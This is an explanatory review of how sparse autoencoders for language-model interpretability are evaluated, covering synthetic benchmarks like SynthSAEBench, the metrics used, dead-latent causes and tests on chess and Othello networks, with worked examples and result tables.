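# Whether simple tests of sparse autoencoders predict performance on realistic language-model tasks

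## What sparse autoencoders are and why they are hard to evaluate

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can interpret. SAEs are a core tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs. Nobody knows the correct parts for a real language model, so researchers often test SAEs in simpler settings where they know the answer: artificial data, networks trained on board games, or individual language tasks whose mechanisms earlier work has identified. It is an open question whether success in those settings predicts success at the tasks people want SAEs for.

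### Activations, superposition and linear representation

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer is called the model's activation at that layer, and it typically has hundreds or thousands of entries, called neurons. Activations are hard to interpret because individual neurons rarely seem to stand for a single concept, and many respond to several unrelated ones.

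Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explained this by superposition: a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if each concept gets a direction in the activation space and the directions overlap a little. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one concept is active, others with overlapping directions look slightly active too. Interference stays low as long as concepts are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input. Their toy network had five features to store in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important when the features were dense, but stored extra ones at overlapping angles when they were sparse.

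Underneath this account lies the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation $x$ is a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is present, and most of the $z_i$ are zero. A "feature" in this sense is a concept the model itself uses, whether or not anyone has found it.

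*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation is the equation above. Linear accessibility is the further claim that a dot product with some "probe vector" can recover each $z_i$ from $x$. Linear accessibility requires more dimensions. When at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(m/k)$ is enough if any decoding method is allowed, whereas linear decoding needs roughly $k^2\log m$. In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so superposition on a very large scale is at least mathematically possible.

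It is less clear how much of a real model fits the equation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some features are approximately linear directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the name covers a family of different claims. They also point out that some models represent days of the week and months as circles, which take up two dimensions and so can't be captured by a single direction. The strong form matters most for testing because synthetic data is usually generated to satisfy it.

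### How an SAE works

An SAE tries to recover the weighted sum from activations alone. It has an encoder, which turns the activation $x$ into a much longer vector $h$ of mostly zeros, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from $h$:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $h$ is a latent, and each latent has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

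$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first part of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latent activations (the L1 norm) times a constant $\lambda$, which pushes most latents to zero. The decoder directions must have length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking $h$ and enlarging the decoder to match, without making $h$ any sparser.

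Suppose activations have two entries and an SAE has three latents, with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$. The encoder uses the same three directions, and all biases are zero. For the input $x = (2, 0.5)$, the three dot products are 2, −0.8 and −1.6. ReLU sets the negatives to zero, so $h = (2, 0, 0)$ and the reconstruction is $(2, 0)$. The squared error is 0.25 and, with $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 2, for a total loss of 2.25. Lowering the first latent's bias to −0.5 reduces that latent to 1.5 and raises the error to 0.5, but the total loss drops to 2. Training therefore favours the worse reconstruction, a known side effect of the L1 penalty called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler example, in which an SAE with a single latent reconstructs 1/2 where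 the right value is 1.

Interference appears when two concepts are active at once. If the model has written strength 2 along $d_1$ and strength 1 along $d_2$, then $x = (1.4, 0.8)$. With the biases back at zero, the dot products are 1.4, −0.2 and −1.48. The SAE misses the second concept and underestimates the first, even though all three of its directions are exactly right. A different encoder that reads the first two latents with $(1, 0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$ recovers 2 and 1 exactly. But it misses the first concept when the first and third each have strength 1, a case in which the original encoder detects both. The example also illustrates a general result proved by Garg and colleagues, that the vector that reads a feature can differ from the vector that writes it, as long as each reading vector is nearly at right angles to the other features' writing vectors.

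Most SAE variants change how the encoder chooses its latents, or what the loss penalises:

- The ReLU SAE is the version above.
- The Gated SAE, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, decides which latents fire separately from how strongly they fire, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first decision.
- The TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and needs no penalty.
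- The BatchTopK SAE spreads the same budget over a whole batch of inputs, so that some inputs can use more latents than others.
- The JumpReLU SAE, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent a threshold, zeroes anything below it and leaves anything above it unchanged.
- The Matryoshka SAE adds up the losses of nested subsets of the latents, so that the smallest subset has to rebuild the input alone and tends to hold general concepts.
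- The Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder and picks latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what is still unexplained.

### L0, explained variance and loss recovered

Researchers can compute three standard measurements for any SAE without knowing a single true feature. L0 is the average number of active latents per input:

$$\text{L0} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h(x)\|_0$$

Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the total spread of the activations:

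$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|_2^2 - \|\mathbb{E}\,x\|_2^2}$$

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction. The measure treats every part of the activation alike, including parts that make little difference to the model's output.

Loss recovered deals with that by putting the reconstruction back into the model and checking how well it still predicts the next token:

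$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. A perfect SAE scores 1 and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0. Zeroing an activation raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues found that their largest SAE scored 98.2% on this kind of measure when they put its reconstructions into GPT-4, yet the resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

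### The missing list of correct features

All three measurements show how compactly and accurately an SAE rebuilds activations, but not whether its latents match the model's features. In the two-concept case above, a single latent pointing along $(1.4, 0.8)$ would rebuild the input perfectly with a penalty of about 1.6. The correct pair of latents would rebuild it equally well, but with a penalty of 3. On this input, the incorrect latent therefore gives a sparser reconstruction and a lower training loss.

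*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs on language models, gives an extreme example of this. An infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping one latent for each possible activation vector. It would be a lookup table whose latents explained nothing about how the model represents anything. Gao and colleagues made the same point a year earlier. No real SAE is infinitely wide, but the example shows that an SAE with a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction isn't always a better SAE.

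Sparsity can also discourage merging features that often occur together. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) illustrates this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins one word for the pair. The word saves effort until a tree appears alone and the speaker needs a clumsy phrase to exclude the sidewalk. The paper proves that if activations follow the linear equation exactly, with at most $K$ features active at once and a rich enough variety of combinations, then any smaller dictionary that still describes every input must sometimes use at least $2K$ features. Under those assumptions, there is one best list of features, which gives some reason to expect training to move towards it.

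These assumptions may not hold, though, and existing SAEs give reason to doubt them. Peng and colleagues note that SAEs differing only in their random seed learn different features, and that a broad feature in a small SAE can split into several narrow ones in a larger SAE. They argue that this fits their theory, because an SAE with too few latents should learn the most common features first and rarer ones only as it grows. Even if they are right, researchers still have nothing to check a trained SAE against.

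Researchers compare SAE designs on proxy metrics, which are scores meant to stand for quality, and later work builds on the winning design. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) explains that this process produces cumulative gains if the metrics rank SAEs reliably. Otherwise, researchers put effort into changes that only look better and miss real improvements. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that a usable SAE does not strictly require the linear representation hypothesis to be true, because a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be worth having even if the model does some of its computation in another way. SAEs then have to be justified by their usefulness, which researchers can measure directly, though slowly and one task at a time.

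### What a simple test could predict

Direct measurement is slow, so a quick test with known answers would be valuable if it predicted what direct measurement would show. "Predict" can mean three different things here, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The most ambitious use of a simple test is to predict how well an SAE will do on a real task, such as detecting harmful requests in conversations. If an SAE recovers 90% of the features in an artificial dataset, that score carries over only if the two settings are about equally hard for the SAE, and there is little reason to think they are. The SAE's usefulness on the real task depends on which concepts matter for the task, whether the model represents them as single directions, and how good the competing methods are. An SAE that finds 90% of a model's features is no help if it misses the one the task needs, or if a simple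 classifier trained on the raw activations already does better.

A test could badly misjudge how well SAE methods will score on a real task and still rank them correctly. Suppose methods A, B and C score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on synthetic data and 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5 on a real task. The synthetic scores are far too high, but they put the methods in the right order. The order holds when the extra difficulty of the real task lowers all the scores about equally. The ranking becomes unreliable when a method leads because of some particular feature of the test. Matryoshka SAEs, for instance, should gain from data in which general concepts contain specific ones, so their lead could depend on how much of that structure the designer included. Rankings are also fragile when methods score close together, and the comparisons that guide SAE research are mostly between close variants. A test might predict the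 general performance of such variants well and still rank them wrongly.

Of the findings from toy datasets, the kinds of failure carry over most easily to language models, because the same cause will produce the same failure in both. For example, every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with one latent for "pig" and another for "mammal" must activate both whenever a pig is mentioned. It can activate one fewer latent by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead. Researchers call this absorption. It results from a sparsity penalty and a hierarchy of concepts, and both are present whether the SAE is trained on a toy dataset or a language model. A toy dataset cannot show how often absorption happens in a real model or how much it harms performance on a task.

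Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) make a related argument for their synthetic benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, which they call a "controlled lower-bound test". They argue that an SAE design that fails when the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction is unlikely to work on a real model, where the hypothesis may not hold. Passing the test, however, gives little evidence of how a design will handle features that are not linear. The argument also assumes that the artificial data is no harder than real data in other respects, such as how much the feature directions overlap or how often features fire together. This is plausible for a careful benchmark but needs checking.

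### From synthetic data to realistic tasks

The table orders the available tests roughly by how closely the setting resembles actual use. In the lower rows, the setting is more realistic and the tester knows less about the right answer.

| Setting | What the tester knows | What separates it from realistic use |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Every feature's direction and every time it fires | There is no language model, and the data follows the designer's assumptions |
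| Board games | The exact state of the board at each move | The model learned from game records instead of natural text |
| Single language tasks | The few variables that the task depends on | One narrow behaviour stands in for all the others |
| Proxy metrics on a language model | Labels for some concepts, or only the quality of the reconstruction | The score is not itself a use |
| Realistic tasks | Whether the result beats the best method without an SAE | Nothing, but a poor result does not reveal its cause |

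Only synthetic data has strictly known features. Elhage and colleagues used it for that reason, but cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In a board game, the tester knows which piece is on each square but has to assume that the network represents the position in those terms. The best-known single task is indirect object identification, which involves completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers had already worked out how the small language model GPT-2 does this, so they could build a reference set of features for the task by hand. Karvonen and colleagues object that board-game metrics cannot be applied to language models and that the hand-built approach needs new knowledge for every new task.

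Proxy metrics and realistic tasks overlap. SAEBench includes a test of removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model alongside scores that are mainly diagnostic, and a developer might want that removal for its own sake. A task is realistic when someone wants the result and the SAE is compared with the best method that doesn't use one.

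## Tests on synthetic data with known features

In a synthetic test, a program instead of a language model generates activations from a list of known feature directions. The researcher trains an SAE on those activations and can then compare the SAE's latents with the list.

### From toy networks to a standard benchmark

These tests descend from the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, although that experiment involved no SAE. The network compresses a vector of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

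$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction the network gives to one feature. The network learns these directions in training, so the experiment shows how it arranges features when it has more features than dimensions. With five features, two dimensions and each feature absent 80% of the time, the network stored the four most important features as two pairs of opposite directions and dropped the fifth. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon. Later work on the same model, such as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), distinguishes a partial phase, in which directions overlap but the network still leaves out some features, from a full phase, in which it represents every feature.

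Synthetic tests of SAEs usually don't use this network. The researcher chooses the feature directions, so all the features are certain to be present in the activations and the SAE only has to recover them.

Most papers that propose a new SAE design include a small test of this kind. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that these tests are too small, too unrealistic and too different from one another to compare designs. Some have fewer than ten independent features, and others use a dataset that one team made to study one effect. When the features are unrelated, an SAE can't absorb a general concept into a more specific one or merge features that often occur together, so a design can do well even if it would make both errors on realistic data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) add that earlier synthetic studies typically used SAEs with about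 twice as many latents as activation dimensions. In practice the ratio is often 32 or more, which makes the right directions harder to find.

### How SynthSAEBench generates its data

SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in a space of 768 dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. Each feature gets a random direction $d_i$ of length 1, and the program then adjusts the directions slightly to reduce their overlap. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the interference from this overlap superposition noise. It shrinks with the square root of the number of dimensions and grows very slowly with the number of features.

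For each activation, the program first decides which features fire. It draws a number $g_i$ for each feature from a bell curve and compares it with a threshold:

$$z_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i), \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $p_i$ is the feature's firing rate and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts it into a threshold. A feature that fires 5% of the time has a threshold of 1.64, because 5% of draws from a standard normal distribution exceed 1.64. The rates follow a Zipf distribution, as word frequencies do, so a few features fire often and most fire rarely. They range from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest.

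The program also correlates the draws, so some pairs of features fire together more often than they would by chance and others less often. The default settings imply that these correlations are weak, typically about 0.05 or -0.05 between two features' draws.

The hierarchy creates much stronger dependence between features. The program arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, each with one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. The other 5,504 features stand alone. A child can fire only when its parent does, and at most one child of each parent can fire at a time. A tree might have "animal" at its root, "dog" and "bird" below it, and "golden retriever" below "dog". These rules alone would make the lower features far too rare, so the program raises their chances. If "animal" has a rate of 20% and "dog" should have a rate of 5%, "dog" gets a 25% chance whenever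 "animal" fires, plus a little more to make up for the times when "bird" fires instead.

The program then gives each firing feature a strength $c_i$, which averages 5 for the most common features and 4 for the rarest. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. If "animal" has a strength of 6 when its average is 5, a "dog" strength of 4.5 becomes 5.4. The activation is the weighted sum of the directions, plus a small constant vector:

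$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

About 34 features are active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect SAEs on language models to have fewer latents than the model has features. Training one SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end GPU.

### Scoring latents against true features

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the latents point in the right directions. It pairs latents with features one to one, in whichever way makes the total similarity highest, and averages the similarity of the pairs:

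$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

$L$ is the number of latents, $N$ is the number of features, and $w_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$.

An SAE can get a high MCC even when half of its latents are mixtures of features. Suppose there are two features, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the SAE has two latents. One latent equals the first feature and the other lies halfway between the two features, at $(0.71, 0.71)$. The best pairing gives similarities of 1 and 0.71, so the MCC is $(1 + 0.71)/2$, or about 0.85. The baseline is also above zero, since in SynthSAEBench even a random direction has a similarity of roughly 0.15 with its nearest feature.

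The F1 score measures whether latents fire at the right times. It compares each latent with the feature that its direction most resembles. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is really present, recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires, and F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

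In the two-feature example, suppose each feature is present on 10% of inputs, independently of the other, and the mixed latent fires whenever either is present. It fires on 19% of inputs, so its precision is 0.53, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.69. The first latent has an F1 of 1, so the average is 0.84. F1 therefore penalizes the mixture about as little as MCC does, and only the low precision shows the problem. F1 also doesn't require latents to match different features, so many copies of one good latent would all score well. The benchmark reports the share of latents with distinct best matches to detect this duplication.

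### Results by architecture

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso publish results for five SAE designs at two levels of sparsity. An L0 of 25 roughly matches how many of the 4,096 most common features are active at once. Ideally, an SAE of this width would learn those 4,096 features.

| Design | F1 (L0 25) | F1 (L0 20) | MCC (L0 25) | MCC (L0 20) | Explained variance (L0 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.860 | 0.793 | 0.746 | 0.779 |
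| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.743 | 0.795 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.818 | 0.757 | 0.753 | 0.792 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.556 | 0.578 | 0.604 | 0.583 | 0.765 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.444 | 0.693 | 0.675 | 0.835 |

Matryoshka SAEs have the best F1 at both levels but the second-worst reconstruction, ahead of only the ReLU design. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct best but have the worst F1. Repeated training runs differ by less than 0.005 on all of these scores, so the larger gaps are not due to chance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report the same contrast between Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs on language models.

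Matryoshka's lead depends on the sparsity level. It is ahead by 0.15 on F1 at an L0 of 25, but by only 0.04 at an L0 of 20, where BatchTopK has a slightly higher MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute Matryoshka's drop to latents that almost never fire at low L0. They attribute the improvement in JumpReLU and BatchTopK at an L0 of 20 to absorption. An SAE with absorption needs fewer latents per input, so an L0 of 25 presumably makes it fire some that it shouldn't.

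No SAE design comes close to a supervised probe. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the true labels to train a logistic regression classifier for each of the 4,096 most common features, and these classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.974. SAEs are trained without those labels, but the result shows that a linear readout of the activations can detect almost every time these features fire.

To find out why Matching Pursuit reconstructs so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, with fewer dimensions causing more overlap between features. More overlap lowered the explained variance of every other design but raised Matching Pursuit's, even as its F1 and MCC fell. Matching Pursuit chooses each latent to fit what earlier latents left unexplained, so it can use one that happens to point in a helpful direction. A latent with a similarity of 0.15 to a missing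 feature can account for about 2% of that feature's contribution to the variance. At 256 dimensions, the nearest similarity would be about 0.26, which raises this to 7%. Enough of these accidental fits improve the reconstruction, even though the latents' own features are absent from the input.

Most other changes to the data made little difference to the ranking. Making features rarer did not change it, and the number of independent patterns of correlation had almost no effect. Stronger correlations slightly lowered F1, but this was a mild test because the generator scales correlations back down above a certain strength. Even the highest setting implies a typical correlation of only about 0.08. Greater variation in firing strength did change the ranking. F1 fell for every design and MCC rose, and the plain ReLU SAE ended up with the best MCC, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not explain.

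### Whether the hierarchy favours Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs should gain most from data in which general concepts contain specific ones, and two-thirds of the features in SynthSAEBench belong to trees. The Matryoshka SAEs in the study also have nested subsets of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, sizes that may suit those trees especially well. The smallest matches the number of roots, 128, and the next two are not far from the number of features in the top two levels (640) and the top three levels (2,688). This could be a coincidence, since powers of two are a common choice for both subset sizes and numbers of roots, but on a real model nobody would know which sizes to pick.

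The ablations don't show whether hierarchy is the source of Matryoshka's advantage, because none of them removes the hierarchy. One makes it deeper, with two children per parent and six levels below the root. Full trees of that shape would contain 16,256 of the 16,384 features. Matryoshka still came first on F1 and MCC, as expected if hierarchy is the source.

Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on data with no hierarchy, made of 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered almost none. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three 7–9%. Matryoshka had no lead here, but this data differs from SynthSAEBench both in lacking a hierarchy and in having feature directions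 that overlap more than twice as much.

The same group also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka came last. They measured the similarity between each true feature and its nearest latent, without one-to-one pairing. With 20 active latents, TopK scored 0.64 and Matryoshka 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, but BatchTopK and JumpReLU also beat Matryoshka. The explained variance reached 0.95, well above any score in the table, so the two groups must have trained their SAEs under quite different settings. Hierarchy in the data is evidently not enough to put Matryoshka first. Retraining the original five designs with the trees switched off, which the benchmark's software already allows, would show how much hierarchy contributes to Matryoshka's ranking.

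### What failing or passing the benchmark shows

The lower-bound argument for SynthSAEBench holds only if the benchmark is no harder than a real model, but its features may well overlap more than a real model's do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that in a model with 6,000 or more dimensions, even ten trillion random directions would have an average similarity to their nearest neighbor below 0.1, compared with 0.15 in the benchmark. They chose 0.15 to resemble a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, a small model with about 2,000 dimensions. Matching Pursuit, which does worse as overlap increases, might therefore do better on a large model than its score suggests. But the features of real models probably don't point in random directions, and if related concepts lie close together, their features could overlap much more than the benchmark's do.

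Every feature in SynthSAEBench is linear, yet every SAE design still falls well short of the probes. Nonlinear features are therefore not needed to explain poor performance, which weakens a common defence of SAEs that do badly on language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and conclude that the bottleneck is SAE design and training, not the linear representation hypothesis. That doesn't follow for language models, where both could be at fault.

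A high score is weaker evidence than a low one. For example, in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin had Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, try to raise the benchmark scores with little supervision. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, matching the probes. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84, close to the roughly 0.87 that Chanin obtained by training a decoder of the same width on the true feature strengths.

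One of Claude's changes came from a 2010 method called LISTA. The modified encoder subtracts its first reconstruction from the activation, encodes the remainder, adds 30% of the result to the original encoding and then selects the latents again. On language models this version "seems to break", and with a smaller correction Chanin could not distinguish any gain from noise. The other changes have no decisive results on language models either. Chanin suspects that part of the improvement comes from tuning to this one synthetic dataset. Even on the benchmark, too many correction steps improved reconstruction but made the latents track the true features less well, much as in Matching Pursuit.

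### Activation outliers and dead latents

A smaller synthetic experiment has a clearer connection to real networks. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) investigated why some SAEs have many dead latents, which never activate on any input. With identical settings, almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

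They traced the difference to dimensions that are large on every input. If $\mu$ is the average activation, the dot product of latent $i$'s encoder direction with an input splits into two parts:

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. If a latent has a weight of −0.01 on that dimension, the dimension contributes about −10 to the latent on every input, and the other dimensions are unlikely to raise the total above zero. The latent then receives no training signal of its own, so it can revive only if other parts of the SAE change first.

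Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the outliers by $\gamma = \|\mu\| / \|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ contains the standard deviation of each dimension. At the start of training, the share of latents that ReLU keeps permanently at zero should be

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi(-C/\gamma)$$

with $C$ about 4.26 for 100,000 test inputs. The formula gives almost no dead latents when $\gamma$ is 1, 20% when it is 5 and 34% when it is 10, with a limit of 50%. TopK SAEs can lose many more, because a latent must also beat its competitors. An SAE that keeps 64 of 8,192 latents could have up to 99.2% dead.

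The synthetic data had 100 features in 50 dimensions, with exactly five active at a time and a constant offset of size $\gamma$ in one dimension. As the researchers increased $\gamma$ and kept everything else the same, the number of dead latents rose throughout. Subtracting the average activation fixed the problem. At a $\gamma$ of 40, it raised the average similarity between the true features and their nearest latents from 0.38 to 0.97.

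Researchers can measure $\gamma$ in any network, unlike the amount of hierarchy in a language model. Simon and colleagues measured it for 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, images, proteins and genomes. They compared it with the initial share of dead latents using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rank cases in the same order. The correlation was 0.82 for deaths caused by ReLU and 0.89 for those caused by TopK. Subtracting the average also helped on real activations. On ESM3, a protein model, an SAE with 2,048 latents and this fix captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an SAE four times as large without it.

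The synthetic data did not reveal a second cause of dead latents. In Evo1, a genomic model, four directions account for 99% of the variation in activations, so 73% of SAE latents were still dead at the start of training even after the researchers subtracted the average activation. The fix could do little for the language models in the study, because the researchers could already train SAEs on all of them without dead latents.

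## Tests on board games and single language tasks

The activations in a synthetic test may lack whatever makes a trained network's activations hard to decompose. For a more realistic test, researchers can use activations from a network that learned its own features, provided they choose a game or task for which they can write an answer key. The key lists what the network should represent, such as the piece on each square of a chessboard, but not the corresponding directions in activation space. Researchers therefore also train linear probes on the activations to confirm that the network represents the items in the key. Most of these tests date from 2024.

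### Networks trained on chess and Othello

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two networks built like small language models, each with eight layers and 512-dimensional activations. One had learned Othello from 20 million games of random legal moves, and the other had learned chess from 16 million human games. In Othello, players capture discs by trapping them between their own. Neither network receives the board position as input. The chess network continues text such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", yet 99.8% of the moves it predicts are legal.

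The answer key for chess has 768 yes-or-no properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. The key for Othello has 128, because Othello has only two kinds of disc. Chess also has a list of strategic properties, such as whether the player to move is in check. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs per game, each with either 4,096 or 8,192 latents, on activations taken after the sixth layer. They scored the SAEs on two metrics.

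Coverage measures whether individual latents match individual properties. It treats a latent as a detector that is on whenever its activation exceeds some fraction $t$ of its maximum. For each property $g$ in the key $G$, it takes the F1 score of the best latent $i$ at the best threshold, and then averages over properties:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_{i,\,t}\ F_1(i, t; g)$$

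Board reconstruction measures whether the position can be recovered from all the latents together. The researchers use 1,000 games to label each latent with every property it detects with a precision of at least 0.95. They then predict the board in another 1,000 games, counting a property as present whenever any latent with that label fires, and compute the F1 score of the predicted board.

Coverage and reconstruction scores can differ widely. Suppose a latent fires only when White has a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3, and this happens in 30% of the positions with a white pawn on e4. Its precision for the pawn is 1.0 and its recall is 0.3, so its F1 is only 0.46 and it adds little to coverage. It still counts for reconstruction because the pawn is always there when it fires. Three such latents, each covering a different 30% of the cases, would together raise recall to 0.9 and F1 to 0.95, while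 coverage for the pawn would stay at 0.46. An SAE can therefore reconstruct boards well using latents for common groups of pieces. A lookup table with one latent per position would reconstruct them poorly, however, because most positions in the second set of games never occur in the first, so their latents would have no labels.

The table shows the best scores for the positions of pieces and discs.

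| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random-weight network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The first row is a control that uses a network with random weights. Such a network still passes on information about its input, so an SAE might pick up the position from the text of the moves even if the network had learned nothing about the board. The low scores in that row show that this effect accounts for very little of the result. Linear probes recover nearly all of the information, and the SAEs miss some of it. An appendix to the study lists lower chess scores for the best SAE, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, so the gap between the SAEs and the probes may be larger than in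 the table.

For Othello, the gap in coverage may be smaller than it looks. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) uses the same scoring suite and reports that the suite divides the total score by 192 properties, even though 64 of them concern empty squares and are never scored. Coverage therefore cannot exceed 128/192, or 0.667. If the 2024 figures were calculated the same way, the average F1 over the other 128 properties was about 0.78 for the trained network and 0.41 for the random one.

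### Properties that are too easy or too hard

The random-weight control also helps to identify properties that make poor test items. These are the coverage scores for some of the strategic properties in chess, with the probe's F1 for comparison:

| Property | Linear probe | SAE, trained network | SAE, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| An en passant capture is available | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
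| The player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| The player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| There is a pin on the board | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Detecting a check is a good test because the SAE on the trained network succeeds and the control fails. Detecting a queen is a poor test, probably because players tend to lose their queens late in the game and even a random network carries information about the move number. The F1 of 0.54 for being able to give check also means little. If a property is true in 35% of positions, a latent that fires on every input has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.35, which gives an F1 of 0.52.

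A different problem arises with forks and pins, on which the probes score below 0.7. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the network doesn't represent either one linearly. If they're right, we shouldn't expect an SAE to find a direction for them.

The researchers also had to remove a shortcut from the main chess test. Early in a game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so much of the position can be predicted from the length of the move list alone. An SAE trained on the first layer, which contains very little information about the board, scored 0.52 on reconstruction when the test included those pieces and 0.01 when it left them out.

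### What the games revealed about SAE design

Karvonen and colleagues used the two games to test a training method of their own, p-annealing, which replaces the L1 penalty with

$$\lambda \sum_i h_i^{\,p}$$

and lowers $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training. At $p = 1$, two latents with a strength of 1 cost as much as one latent with a strength of 2. At $p = 0.2$, the pair costs 2 and the single latent only 1.15, so the penalty comes closer to counting active latents. Training starts at 1 because a low $p$ from the outset tends to trap it in poor solutions.

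ReLU SAEs had better coverage when trained with p-annealing than with the ordinary L1 penalty. With p-annealing, they roughly matched Gated SAEs, which need 50% more computation per input, although Gated SAEs scored higher on loss recovered in some comparisons. The study reports p-annealing results only for the two game networks.

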